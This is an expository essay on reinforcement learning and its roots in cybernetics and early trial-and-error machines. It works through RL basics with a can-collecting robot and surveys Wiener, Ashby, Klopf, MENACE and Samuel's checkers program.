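# Reinforcement learning as the scientific study of agents: its framing, its debts to cybernetics and classical AI, and whether it can be a complete paradigm

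## Reinforcement learning and the claim that it is the study of agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward in the long run. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to give robots motor skills and to tune chatbots. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that RL can also become "the scientific study of agents" if its researchers rely less on three habits: modelling environments while neglecting agents, treating learning as a search that ends once it finds a solution, and assuming that reward can express every goal.

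If the proposal that RL is the scientific study of agents is right, RL supplies the basic vocabulary for anything that pursues goals, whether animal, robot or language model, and RL researchers should be able to explain what goals such a system has and how it learns. Otherwise, RL is a successful branch of engineering whose definitions fit its own problems but not agents in general. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) reply to the proposal from the perspective of artificial-life research in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They think the question of what makes something an agent has become pressing because artificial systems are changing from passive learners into increasingly autonomous ones.

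Abel and colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind and one at New York University, argue that RL can be seen as the study of agents once the three habits are relaxed, but not as it is now taught. The standard material of an RL course then remains as a set of "important special cases" within a wider field.

They see the same aim in two textbooks and in an older science, cybernetics. Most RL students learn the subject from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, then his doctoral student, began developing RL as a general framework in the early 1980s. ACM (2025), the computing society that gave them the Turing Award for this work, described their book as still the standard reference. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the whole field now in its fourth edition, defined AI in 1995 as "the study of agents that receive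 percepts from the environment and perform actions". The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### The basic terms

The agent, in RL, is the part of a system that chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with and cannot change at will. The two take turns. At the start the agent observes the state of the environment, S₀, and picks an action, A₀. One time step later it receives a reward, R₁, which is always a single number, and finds the environment in a new state, S₁. Then it acts again, and the exchange produces a sequence:

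S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

This scheme prescribes a form only for the reward. A time step need not be a fixed interval of real time. An action can be a voltage on a motor or, in one of Sutton and Barto's examples, the decision to go to graduate school. A state can be a raw sensor reading or a symbolic description.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each available action.

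The agent's objective is the return, the total of the rewards still to come. In most work on tasks without a natural end, later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 on every step forever would have an infinite total, and infinite totals don't help in comparing policies. With discounting, the total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. In tasks that end, such as board games, γ can be 1.

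The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Because G equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step onward, values obey a rule of the same shape:

value of a state = expected next reward + γ × expected value of the next state

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and most RL theory is based on it. For the best possible policy, the equation takes the maximum over the available actions.

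Reward measures how good the latest outcome was, while value is a prediction of all the reward that will follow. Value depends on reward, since without reward there would be nothing to predict, but a sensible agent chooses its actions by value. It will therefore accept a low reward now to reach a state from which higher rewards follow.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual mathematical model of an environment. In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto prefer to read this as a requirement on the state rather than an assumption about the world. The state has to contain whatever in the past makes a difference to the future. For example, if a battery becomes more likely to fail the longer it has been low, the state has to include how long it has been low, as in "low for twenty minutes".

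These definitions have hardly changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that covers topics up to today's reasoning models, gives the same list, with the caution that badly designed states, changing conditions and hidden information can all break the model's assumptions.

### A robot that collects cans

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is small enough to solve by hand. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Other software steers it and works its gripper. The agent makes only the high-level decision, and all it has to go on is the charge level, high or low. It can send the robot to search for cans, have it wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, send it back to recharge. If the battery dies during a search, a person has to come and rescue the robot. The book leaves the probabilities and rewards as letters, apart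 from a penalty of 3 for a rescue. With illustrative numbers in place of the letters, the environment looks like this:

| Battery | Action | Result | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Battery stays high | 0.8 | 2 |
| High | Search | Battery drops to low | 0.2 | 2 |
| High | Wait | Battery stays high | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Battery stays low | 0.4 | 2 |
| Low | Search | Battery dies; rescue, then high | 0.6 | −3 |
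| Low | Wait | Battery stays low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | Battery is high | 1 | 0 |

A reward of 2 stands for two cans, the average haul from a search. Let γ be 0.9, and take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". Write H for the value of a high battery under this policy and L for the value of a low one. The Bellman equation gives

H = 2 + 0.9 × (0.8H + 0.2L)

L = 0 + 0.9 × H

Putting the second line into the first gives H = 2 + 0.72H + 0.162H, so 0.118H = 2. Therefore H ≈ 16.95 and L ≈ 15.25.

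To see whether any policy does better, change one decision at a time and go back to the policy afterwards:

- Waiting when high is worth 1 + 0.9 × 16.95 = 16.25, less than 16.95.
- Waiting when low is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15.25 = 14.73, less than 15.25.
- Searching when low earns 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 on average, and the value of what follows is 0.9 × (0.6 × 16.95 + 0.4 × 15.25) = 14.64. The total is 13.64, again less than 15.25.

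No change improves the policy. Only one pair of values can pass this test in every state, so the policy is optimal. The example also shows why an agent should choose actions by their value rather than their immediate reward. When the battery is low, recharging is the better choice even though it earns nothing and waiting earns a can straight away.

That depends on the discount rate γ, though. At γ = 0.5, a robot that waits forever on a low battery has a return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, while one that recharges and goes back to work has a return of only 1.82 from the same state, so the better policy is never to recharge. Recharging becomes better when γ rises above 5/9, or about 0.56. The discount rate is therefore part of the definition of the agent's goal.

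The rescue penalty has a larger effect. With γ back at 0.9 and a penalty of c, searching on a low battery is worth 0.8 − 0.6c + 14.64. This exceeds the 15.25 from recharging once c falls below about 0.32, and the best policy is then to search all the time and run the battery flat. If rescues are free, the values rise to about 17.37 and 15.90, so the robot is doing better by the measure it was given. But over the long run, a robot that never recharges collects only about 170 cans per hundred periods, compared with 167 for one that recharges, and somebody in the office has to fetch it about fifteen times in those hundred periods.

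The robot has the best policy for the goal its designer wrote down, but the designer forgot to count the time of the person who does the fetching. In RL the reward defines the goal, so any wish the reward doesn't reflect has no influence on which policy is best. Sutton and Barto therefore advise that the reward should specify what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should earn reward for winning. If it also earns reward for capturing pieces, it may find a way to capture pieces while losing the game.

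Their exercises contain a less obvious version of the mistake. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and then finds that the robot does not get any faster, because an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both have a return of 1. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would have given faster escapes a higher return.

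A negative reward isn't necessarily a punishment either. If we add 3 to every reward in the can robot's table, a rescue earns 0 and a successful search earns 5. All the values go up by 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, but the best policy stays the same, because only the differences between rewards matter in a task that never ends. In a task that does end, adding a constant can change which policy is best. If the maze robot loses a point for every step, adding 1 to each step's reward removes its reason to leave.

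All these calculations relied on the table. ACM distinguishes RL from the older mathematics on this point, since standard MDP theory assumes the environment is known, while RL allows both the environment and the rewards to be unknown. A robot without the table can average the returns that followed each action in each state, and with enough experience those averages settle on the true values. But it can learn that searching on a low battery is a bad idea only by trying it, and ten tries lead to about six rescues. Every RL agent has to divide its time like this between using what it knows (exploitation) and finding out more (exploration). Sutton and Barto describe the dilemma as still unresolved after decades of mathematical study. They add that it does not arise in the other two main kinds of machine learning, at least in their pure forms: supervised learning, in which the learner gets examples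 with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for structure in data without answers.

### A problem, a class of methods and a field

"Reinforcement learning" refers to a problem, a class of methods that work well on that problem, and the field of research that studies both. The problem is how to act so as to gain as much reward as possible in an environment that the agent does not fully know. Sutton and Barto warn readers to keep the three meanings apart, and write that confusing the problem with the methods has caused many misunderstandings.

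For example, finding a good policy for the can robot without the table is a reinforcement learning problem. One method, Monte Carlo learning, averages the returns from many runs. Another, temporal-difference learning, is Barto and Sutton's best-known contribution and corrects each estimate using the estimate one step later. Solving the Bellman equation from the table, as above, is dynamic programming, which gives the right answer without any learning.

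Sutton and Barto's textbook counts any method well suited to the reinforcement learning problem as an RL method, yet it leaves out evolutionary methods. These test a population of fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. Sutton and Barto grant that such methods can be effective when the space of policies is small or time is plentiful, but object that they ignore which states an individual passes through and which actions it picks during its life. This objection is partly about efficiency, but it also shows that the field has had in mind an agent that learns while it acts, which the formal problem alone does not specify.

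The claim that RL is the study of agents is about the field, so the success of RL methods only weakly supports it. ACM points to ChatGPT, whose makers used RL from human feedback in the second phase of its training. This shows that the method is useful for shaping a language model, but leaves open whether RL has the right concepts for understanding the resulting model. Similarly, the complaint that today's algorithms need too much data does little to weaken the claim, because a science can continue after its tools are replaced.

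Objections to the standard RL problem are more serious, for instance that some goals cannot be expressed as a single number, or that an agent can never finish learning in some environments. Abel and colleagues raise such objections themselves and want the field to move beyond the standard problem. They keep the breadth of Sutton and Barto's original ambition, which was to study "the whole problem of a goal-directed agent interacting with an uncertain environment". Because of that breadth, they call RL a good candidate for a complete paradigm, a shared framework for all research on intelligent agents.

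If one formal problem or a family of methods no longer unifies the field, something else must, and the proposal gives that role to agents. *Learning to Play* (2026), a current textbook on RL and games, also describes the field in terms of agents. It opens its account of the subject by saying that the field "studies the behavior of agents that learn through interaction with their environment". A few lines later, however, it introduces the usual formalism, the MDP, which is a model of environments. The can robot example is similarly lopsided. Seven rows of a table describe the robot's environment exactly, but once the calculation is done, the agent consists of two entries, "search" and "recharge", with no account of what it remembers, how much it can compute or how it would have learned either of them.

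## Goal-seeking in cybernetics: feedback, set points and maximisation

The founders of cybernetics held that a machine has a purpose when the gap between its present state and a target state controls what it does next, whereas the can robot's goal was a column of numbers in a table. A thermostat, for instance, compares the room's temperature with the number on its dial (the set point) and switches the furnace on or off accordingly.

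The idea grew out of anti-aircraft gunnery. A shell took up to twenty seconds to reach an aircraft's height, so gunners had to aim ahead of the plane (Malapi-Nelson, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, 2015). Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would use tracking data to work out where to aim. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the field's founding paper to that project. The paper's third author, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, had worked with Walter Cannon on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other vital quantities within safe limits.

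### Purpose as the correction of error

Scientists of the time distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to put the cause after the effect. A cat runs in order to catch a mouse, but the catch lies in the future and may never happen. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) avoided this difficulty by focusing on the error, which here is the distance between cat and mouse. The cat can see that distance now, so the distance can guide the chase without any influence from the future. Rosenblueth and his colleagues kept the old word "teleology", the study of purposes, for behaviour that such an error controls.

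Their method was to ignore what a thing is made of and look only at what goes in and what comes out. On that basis they divided behaviour again and again into two classes, which gives roughly this scheme:

| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | All the energy comes from outside | A thrown object |
| Active but purposeless | The object supplies energy but heads for no particular final condition | A clock |
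| Purposeful, without feedback | No signal from the goal corrects the act once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback but no prediction | The remaining error guides the act | An amoeba following a source |
| Purposeful, with feedback and prediction | The act aims at where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse |

A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards a final condition, as that of a target-seeking torpedo is. A snake's strike at a frog fits less well, because Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They seem to have counted the strike as purposeful because the snake needs a signal from the frog at some time, even if only before it strikes.

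They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation in time or in space" with something else, and they admitted that this was vague. Their idea of negative feedback, in which a system acts against its own error, was precise. Whether it succeeds depends on the size of the correction. Suppose a machine starts 8 degrees off target and at each step corrects some multiple of its error. If it corrects half of the error, the error shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. If it corrects one and a half times the error, it overshoots but still settles, with errors of 8, −4, 2 and −1. If it corrects two and a half times the error, the swings grow, with errors of 8, −12, 18 and −27.

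Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised those growing swings in patients with a damaged cerebellum. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but it swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, spilling the water. Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that he and Bigelow had started from the engineering side and asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot in this way when they reached for something, and Rosenblueth named one at once. A known fault of machines had led them to a known disorder of people, which supports their view better than the definitions do.

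Wiener named cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman, and he treated thermostats, steam-engine governors and human movement as cases of the same process, feedback. A person picking up a pencil decides to pick it up, not which muscles to contract, and the movement proceeds so that the remaining distance keeps shrinking. By the second edition of *Cybernetics*, in 1961, Wiener could describe the role of feedback in engineering and biology as well established.

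As a general account of goals, however, this fits a torpedo better than it fits the can robot, which searches and recharges indefinitely, with no final condition to mark its success. The 1943 definition also provides no way to express how much a goal is worth or which of two conflicting goals should take priority.

### The torpedo on a rope

Philosophers were less impressed than engineers. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that under the 1943 definition, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. Malapi-Nelson summarises another of Taylor's objections, in which a ship tows a torpedo by a rope fixed to the torpedo's nose. The rope corrects any deviation from the course, and the torpedo may eventually hit the ship, but nobody would say it had that purpose.

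In 1950, a single issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's objection, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and Taylor's rejoinder. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". Malapi-Nelson reports that they dismissed some of the objections as merely verbal and thought Taylor was relying on an outdated, Newtonian picture of causes. They also gave an example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, a later book on feedback and behaviour, in which a car chases a man along a road with the evident purpose of running him down. They asked whether it would make any important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour if a person or a mechanism were steering.

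Under the 1943 classification, the towed torpedo is not purposeful, because all its energy comes from the ship. That makes its behaviour passive, and passive behaviour cannot be purposeful. But this reasoning fails if the torpedo has its own engine and the rope only keeps it on course. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist in Wiener's circle, suggested a better criterion in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. He wrote that energy was immaterial and that information was what went around the circuit. In a guided torpedo, a faint signal from the ship operates the rudder, while no part of the towed one registers where the ship is. This criterion distinguishes the two, but applying it requires looking inside them, which the 1943 method had ruled out.

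Taylor's rejoinder defined acting with a purpose, roughly, as wanting something and believing the act will help bring it about. Taylor also noted that the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat among the examples. Taylor had another worry that still applies, that everything a machine does has many results and an observer has to pick one as the goal. A thermostat heats a room to 20 °C and also adds to the heating bill, and we call the temperature the goal because we know why people buy thermostats.

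### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat works only if somebody has connected it the right way round. If cold switches the furnace off, the error grows and the furnace stays off. In the late 1940s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built a machine he called the homeostat, which could correct this kind of fault in itself.

It had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to the distance of its own magnet from the centre, and the currents it received pushed its magnet to one side or the other. Every connection had a direction and a strength. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* reproduces Ashby's equation for the magnets. With its two constants set to 1, it says that

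acceleration of magnet i = Σₖ (aᵢₖ × position of magnet k) − velocity of magnet i

Here aᵢₖ is the strength of the connection from unit k to unit i, and its sign gives the direction of the push. In the simplest case, one unit feeds back into itself with strength a. If a is negative, the feedback pushes the magnet left when it swings right, and the magnet comes to rest at the centre. If a is positive, the feedback pushes the magnet further in the direction it swings, so it keeps moving away from the centre.

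The machine then worked as follows:

1. As long as the magnets stayed near the centre, the connections did not change. If someone pushed a magnet aside, the currents brought it back.
2. If a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a rotary switch stepped to its next position, which gave the connections new values. Ashby had taken these values from a published table of random numbers.
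3. If the magnet stayed out there, the switch went on stepping at regular intervals and tried one random setting after another. Four switches with 25 positions each allowed 390,625 combinations.
4. Once a setting brought the magnet back, the relay opened and the switch stopped. The machine kept that setting until something drove a magnet out again.

In one run with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved once, and the first new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable and tried new settings until it found some that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable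 again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

Ashby thought animals adapt in the same way. A rat on an electrified floor jumps, squeals and bites at the grid until it happens to press a pedal that stops the shocks, and after about ten trials it goes straight to the pedal. On his account, the shocks keep disturbing the connections in the rat's brain until some arrangement makes the rat press the pedal when shocked. The disturbance then stops, and the arrangement stays in place.

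The homeostat goes beyond the thermostat because the right connections don't have to be specified in advance. It finds them by trial and error, testing only whether the magnets are within their limits. It stops at the first setting that keeps them there, even if another would return them faster. It also doesn't use failed trials to guide later ones. If one setting in a thousand is stable, random search will take about a thousand tries on average, and the next search will take as many again.

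### Klopf's maximisers

A. Harry Klopf, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, thought that this tradition had mistaken the goal. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) cited Ashby's view that most, and perhaps all, of what a normal adult does serves homeostasis. He proposed instead that the primary goal is to maximise some internal quantity. He called this maximal condition heterostasis, and a system that seeks it a heterostat. A heterostat may never reach the maximum, which moves when circumstances change. In this view homeostasis is a subgoal, and animals work hard to stay fed and warm because otherwise they could not get much of the quantity they are trying to maximise.

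Klopf suggested that single neurons are heterostats, each of which acts to maximise the excitation it receives and minimise the inhibition. After a neuron fires, it waits for a few hundred milliseconds. If more excitation follows, it strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire. If inhibition follows, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active, and so becomes less likely to fire in the same situation again. Klopf put the most effective delay at around 400 milliseconds, a figure he took from experiments on Pavlovian conditioning.

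Klopf saw that a neuron could raise its total without learning anything, by setting its inhibitory connections to zero and its excitatory ones to their upper limit. He excluded this because only a neuron that learns when to fire could support learning and survival. That is a good reason for evolution, or an engineer, to prevent the short cut, but the exclusion does not follow from maximisation, which if anything favours the short cut. In a passage from his 1982 book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*, quoted in a 1983 review, Klopf also wrote that neurons seek excitation within limits that normally prevent epilepsy.

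Klopf acknowledged that his argument for the theory was loose. He reasoned that neurons in a brain resemble people in a society, that people seek pleasure (he cited Aristotle on happiness), and that neurons may therefore seek pleasure too. He rested his case on how well the postulate fitted experiments on conditioning and on the electrical polarisation of brain tissue, and then extended the postulate to families, cities and nations. The part of the theory that mattered to RL does not depend on any of this. In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, the report of the Massachusetts project that tested Klopf's ideas, Barto and Sutton (1981) called their devices "adaptive elements" and declined to present them as models of neurons.

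They also made his point about survival more clearly. Evolution selects animals whose behaviour leads to survival and reproduction, but the animals need not pursue either. An animal may just try to get more of certain sensations, such as sweetness. Which sensations it seeks depends on what helped its ancestors survive, so its own survival is a side effect of seeking them, but not an accident.

Sutton and Barto later dedicated their textbook to Klopf. Its preface records his dissatisfaction with how much importance researchers gave to equilibrium-seeking processes in explaining intelligence. He counted both homeostasis and error-correcting pattern classification among these processes. A program that learns to recognise letters from labelled examples receives its error on each example and reduces it towards zero, much as a thermostat does. The complaint is fair to Ashby but less so to Wiener.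 Wiener's 1948 book also sketched a nervous system with a scale from pain to pleasure, in which a rise along the scale strengthened whatever processes were under way.

### What separates a maximiser from a regulator

A thermostat set to 20 °C holds 20 °C whatever heating costs. Now take a controller that maximises a score,

score = −(x − 20)² − λx

where x is the temperature and λ (lambda) is the price of warmth. The best temperature is the one at which the slope of the score, −2(x − 20) − λ, equals zero. That gives x = 20 − λ/2, so the controller settles at 18 °C when λ is 4 and at 16 °C when λ is 8. Someone who visits the house only while λ is 4 cannot distinguish the controller from a thermostat set to 18. When the price doubles, the thermostat stays where it is and the controller moves.

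Either device can be described as the other kind, so this may support Klopf less than it appears to. Any regulator with a set point x* behaves like a maximiser whose reward is −(x − x*)², and the controller behaves like a regulator that keeps the slope of the score at a set point of zero. If both redescriptions are correct, it is unclear whether any difference between the two kinds remains.

Barto and Sutton distinguished error correction from extremum search by what the system knows in advance. Their example of error correction was looking up a name in a phone directory, where the reader knows the name beforehand, can see how far away it is, and can stop on finding it. Their example of extremum search was looking for the best adjective to use in a phrase, where the writer knows only that it should be better than all the others. Even a perfect way of scoring adjectives would not help the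 writer recognise the best one on sight, because whether it is best depends on all the other candidates.

The heating example shows how much the difference matters:

| Temperature | Error, if the target is 20 °C | Score when λ = 4 | Score when λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 °C | −4 | −80 | −144 |
| 17 °C | −3 | −77 | −145 |
| 18 °C | −2 | −76 | −148 |
| 19 °C | −1 | −77 | −153 |
| 20 °C | 0 | −80 | −160 |

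A thermostat's error reading of −2 indicates that the room is too cold, and by how much. A learner that receives only the score has much less information. When λ is 4, a score of −80 could mean that the room is too cold or too warm. The best available score is −76, but the learner cannot tell that from the number alone. If the price doubles while the room is at 18 °C, the score drops to −148, and the learner cannot tell from this alone whether it should change the temperature or whether everything has simply become more expensive. To find out, it has to try other temperatures and compare their scores.

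Describing the controller as a regulator of slope is therefore correct but assumes a lot. If the controller has the formula and the price, it can compute 20 − λ/2 and behave as a thermostat with an adjustable set point. Otherwise, it has to vary the temperature to estimate the slope, and keep doing so in case the price changes. Barto and Sutton noted that a device searching for an extremum often does better if it never settles, whereas an error corrector can stop once it reaches its target.

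Holding the slope at zero does not always find the maximum either. Suppose the heating system runs efficiently at a low and a high setting but wastes fuel in between. The score then has two peaks, and a device that holds the slope at zero may stay on the lower one permanently. Where more is always better, as with cans, the slope never reaches zero, so the device cannot hold it there. Barto and Sutton concluded that any error-correction problem can be turned into an extremum search, but not the other way round.

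The opposite redescription also has a drawback. Rewriting a thermostat's goal as the reward −(x − 20)² leaves the best temperature unchanged but loses the sign of the error, since 18 °C and 22 °C both earn −4. If a learner is told that the maximum reward is zero, it can still detect success at 20 °C. The homeostat can likewise detect when its connections work, but it has no advance information about which ones will. Trial and error alone therefore doesn't make a system a maximiser in Klopf's sense, since the homeostat uses it without ever having to check whether a setting that works is also the best.

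### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, tried to join the two traditions. They kept the reward signal, which proponents of active inference, another theory of behaviour with roots in regulation, do without, and derived it from the state of the body. The body has set points for temperature, water, glucose and so on. Its distance from them all, combined into one number, is the drive, D. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

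reward = D before the action − D after it

Water is therefore worth a lot to a thirsty animal and little or nothing to one that has just drunk. An animal that learns to maximise this reward also learns to keep its body stable, and a short calculation shows why. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

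and collecting the terms for each D gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it can increase the return only by reducing the discounted sum of all later deviations. With γ = 0.9 and a drive of 4, an action that removes the whole deviation at once has a return of 4, while one that removes half now and the other half one step later has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. The animal also can't increase its return by starving itself before eating. If it lets the drive rise from 0 to 3 and then brings it back to 0 on the next step, it loses 3 and regains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

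The result depends on discounting. At γ = 1 the intermediate terms cancel, and only the first and last values of the drive count. A week of hunger would then not reduce the total reward, provided a meal came at the end.

The combination adds foresight to a thermostat, which otherwise responds only after an error occurs. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. After several injections that follow the same cue, the rat begins to warm itself when the cue appears, before the alcohol has taken effect. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated rat also acts early, because becoming slightly too warm now prevents a larger deviation later. The simulation fits existing data, so it shows that the theory can explain such behaviour, but not that animals compute rewards in this way.

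The theory also needs an assumption about how an animal judges a meal's effect on its body, because digestion takes far longer than eating. Keramati and Gutkin assumed that the animal estimates this effect from taste. The reward depends on that estimate, so a sweetener without calories can produce some reward even though the animal still needs food.

In Barto and Sutton's terms, a homeostatic learner solves both kinds of problem at once. The process that computes the drive has its set points in advance, while the process that chooses actions receives only a number and must learn by trial and error which actions increase it. Keramati and Gutkin took the set points as given, so their theory covers how an animal learns to satisfy its needs but not how it came to have them.

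## Learning from evaluation: trial-and-error machines from Turing to Barto and Sutton

A learner that receives only a number has to find out for itself which action would have earned a higher one. Suppose it has three buttons. A always pays 4, B pays 7 and C pays 9, but the learner doesn't know this. It could get either of two kinds of feedback:

| Button pressed | Evaluative feedback | Instructive feedback |
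|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | C was correct |
| B | 7 | C was correct |
| C | 9 | C was correct |

Evaluative feedback indicates how good the chosen action was. It depends entirely on that action and does not show whether another would have been better. Instructive feedback identifies the correct action and is the same whatever the learner did.

A learner needs only one press to find out which button is best if the feedback is instructive. If the feedback is evaluative, a learner that has pressed B and received 7 cannot tell whether 7 is the most it can get or the least. If it then presses A, it learns that B is better than A, but still nothing about C. When rewards vary, trying every button once isn't enough. Suppose C gives 18 half the time and nothing the other half. A learner that gets nothing on its first press of C, and from then on always picks the button with the best average so far, will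 never go back to it. In Sutton and Barto's textbook, this kind of learner finds the best action in only about a third of 2,000 random problems with ten actions each. A learner that picks at random one time in ten usually finds it.

Both kinds of feedback can arrive as a number, so people easily confuse them. If a learner's output is 0.4 and the right output is 1, the error is 0.6, but a teacher must know the right output to calculate it. A teacher can give a reward without knowing the right output. Barto's example is bodily movement, which one can judge without knowing anything about the nerve activity that produced it.

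### The Law of Effect and the first machines

The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in crates that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats clawed and pushed at everything until something worked, and over repeated trials they got out sooner. According to Thorndike's Law of Effect, which he stated in 1911, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change.

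Thorndike's law combines search with memory, which he called "selecting and connecting". Ashby's homeostat could select a setting that worked, but it did not connect settings with situations, so it had to search again after each new disturbance. A cat that has connected the lever with the crate searches less each time and eventually not at all. Learning theorists have argued about the law ever since, and Thorndike himself revised it to allow for differences between the effects of reward and punishment, but it was simple enough to build into a machine.

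Alan Turing described a trial-and-error machine in a 1948 report. Whenever the machine reached a configuration for which it had no instruction, it would choose an action at random and record it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them all permanent. Suppose the machine has made three tentative entries, two of them good. Pain would erase the good entries along with the bad one, while pleasure would make the bad one permanent too. Barto notes that Turing did little to develop the idea.

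Other people built electromechanical devices. Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse, Theseus, found its way through a maze by trial and error in the early 1950s, while relays under the floor stored the directions that had worked. In his 1954 Princeton dissertation, Marvin Minsky, later one of the founders of AI, described a machine whose parts were meant to resemble the modifiable connections between nerve cells. He called these parts SNARCs, for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators. Each part passed a signal on with a certain probability and briefly recorded that it had done so. When the operator gave a reward, a motor raised that probability only in the parts that had recently passed a signal.

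In 1961 and 1963, Donald Michie described MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) without electricity. It had a matchbox for each position it could face, filled with beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator opened the box for the current position and drew a bead at random.

An empty board has only three different opening moves (corner, side and centre), since the rest are rotations of these. The opening box began with four beads for each, giving each move a 4 in 12 (33%) chance. If MENACE opened in the centre and won, the operator put the centre bead back with three more of the same colour, raising the chance of that opening to 7 in 15 (47%). If it lost, the operator kept the bead, and the chance fell to 3 in 11 (27%). After a draw, the operator put the bead back with one more of the same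 colour.

The boxes for late moves held fewer beads. With three squares left, a box held one bead per square, so a single loss reduced the chance of repeating that last move from 33% to zero. Michie had in effect decided in advance that late moves deserve more blame than early ones.

With R. A. Chambers, Michie then applied the same idea to balancing a pole. The pole is hinged to a cart that runs on a short track, and at every time step a controller has to push the cart left or right. Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith had solved a version of this task in 1964, but with instructive feedback from a teacher who could already balance the pole. BOXES, the program Michie and Chambers published in 1968, received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

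BOXES divided the possible combinations of position, angle and speed into regions and treated each region like a matchbox. For each region it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it favoured the push after which the pole had stayed up longer. It therefore counted a push made two steps before a fall as bad and one made five hundred steps before as good. After about 600 trials the program kept the pole up for 72,000 time steps.

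### Credit assignment and Samuel's checkers program

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky named a difficulty that all these machines faced, the credit-assignment problem, which is how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it. If MENACE blundered but won because its opponent failed to notice, the win added three beads for the blunder too. Over many games these errors in credit average out, because blunders turn up more often in lost games, but this takes time, especially in a game like checkers, which has far more moves than noughts and crosses.

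Arthur Samuel had already found a faster method for the checkers program he described in 1959. The program scored each board position with a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it would reach, and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. This gave the present position what Samuel called a backed-up score, and the program adjusted its weights to bring the direct score closer to the backed-up one.

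Suppose a position has a direct score of 3, but the most likely line of play leads to a position that scores only 1. The program can lower the earlier position's score immediately, without waiting for the end of the game and without penalizing the opening for a mistake made twenty moves later. As Sutton described it in 1988, the program used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation.

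The weakness of this method is that it only requires the scores to agree with one another, so a formula that scored every position at zero would satisfy it and still be useless. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight on piece advantage, which correlates closely with winning. In RL, the comparison includes a reward that the learner cannot adjust, which serves the same purpose.

### From evaluation to pattern recognition

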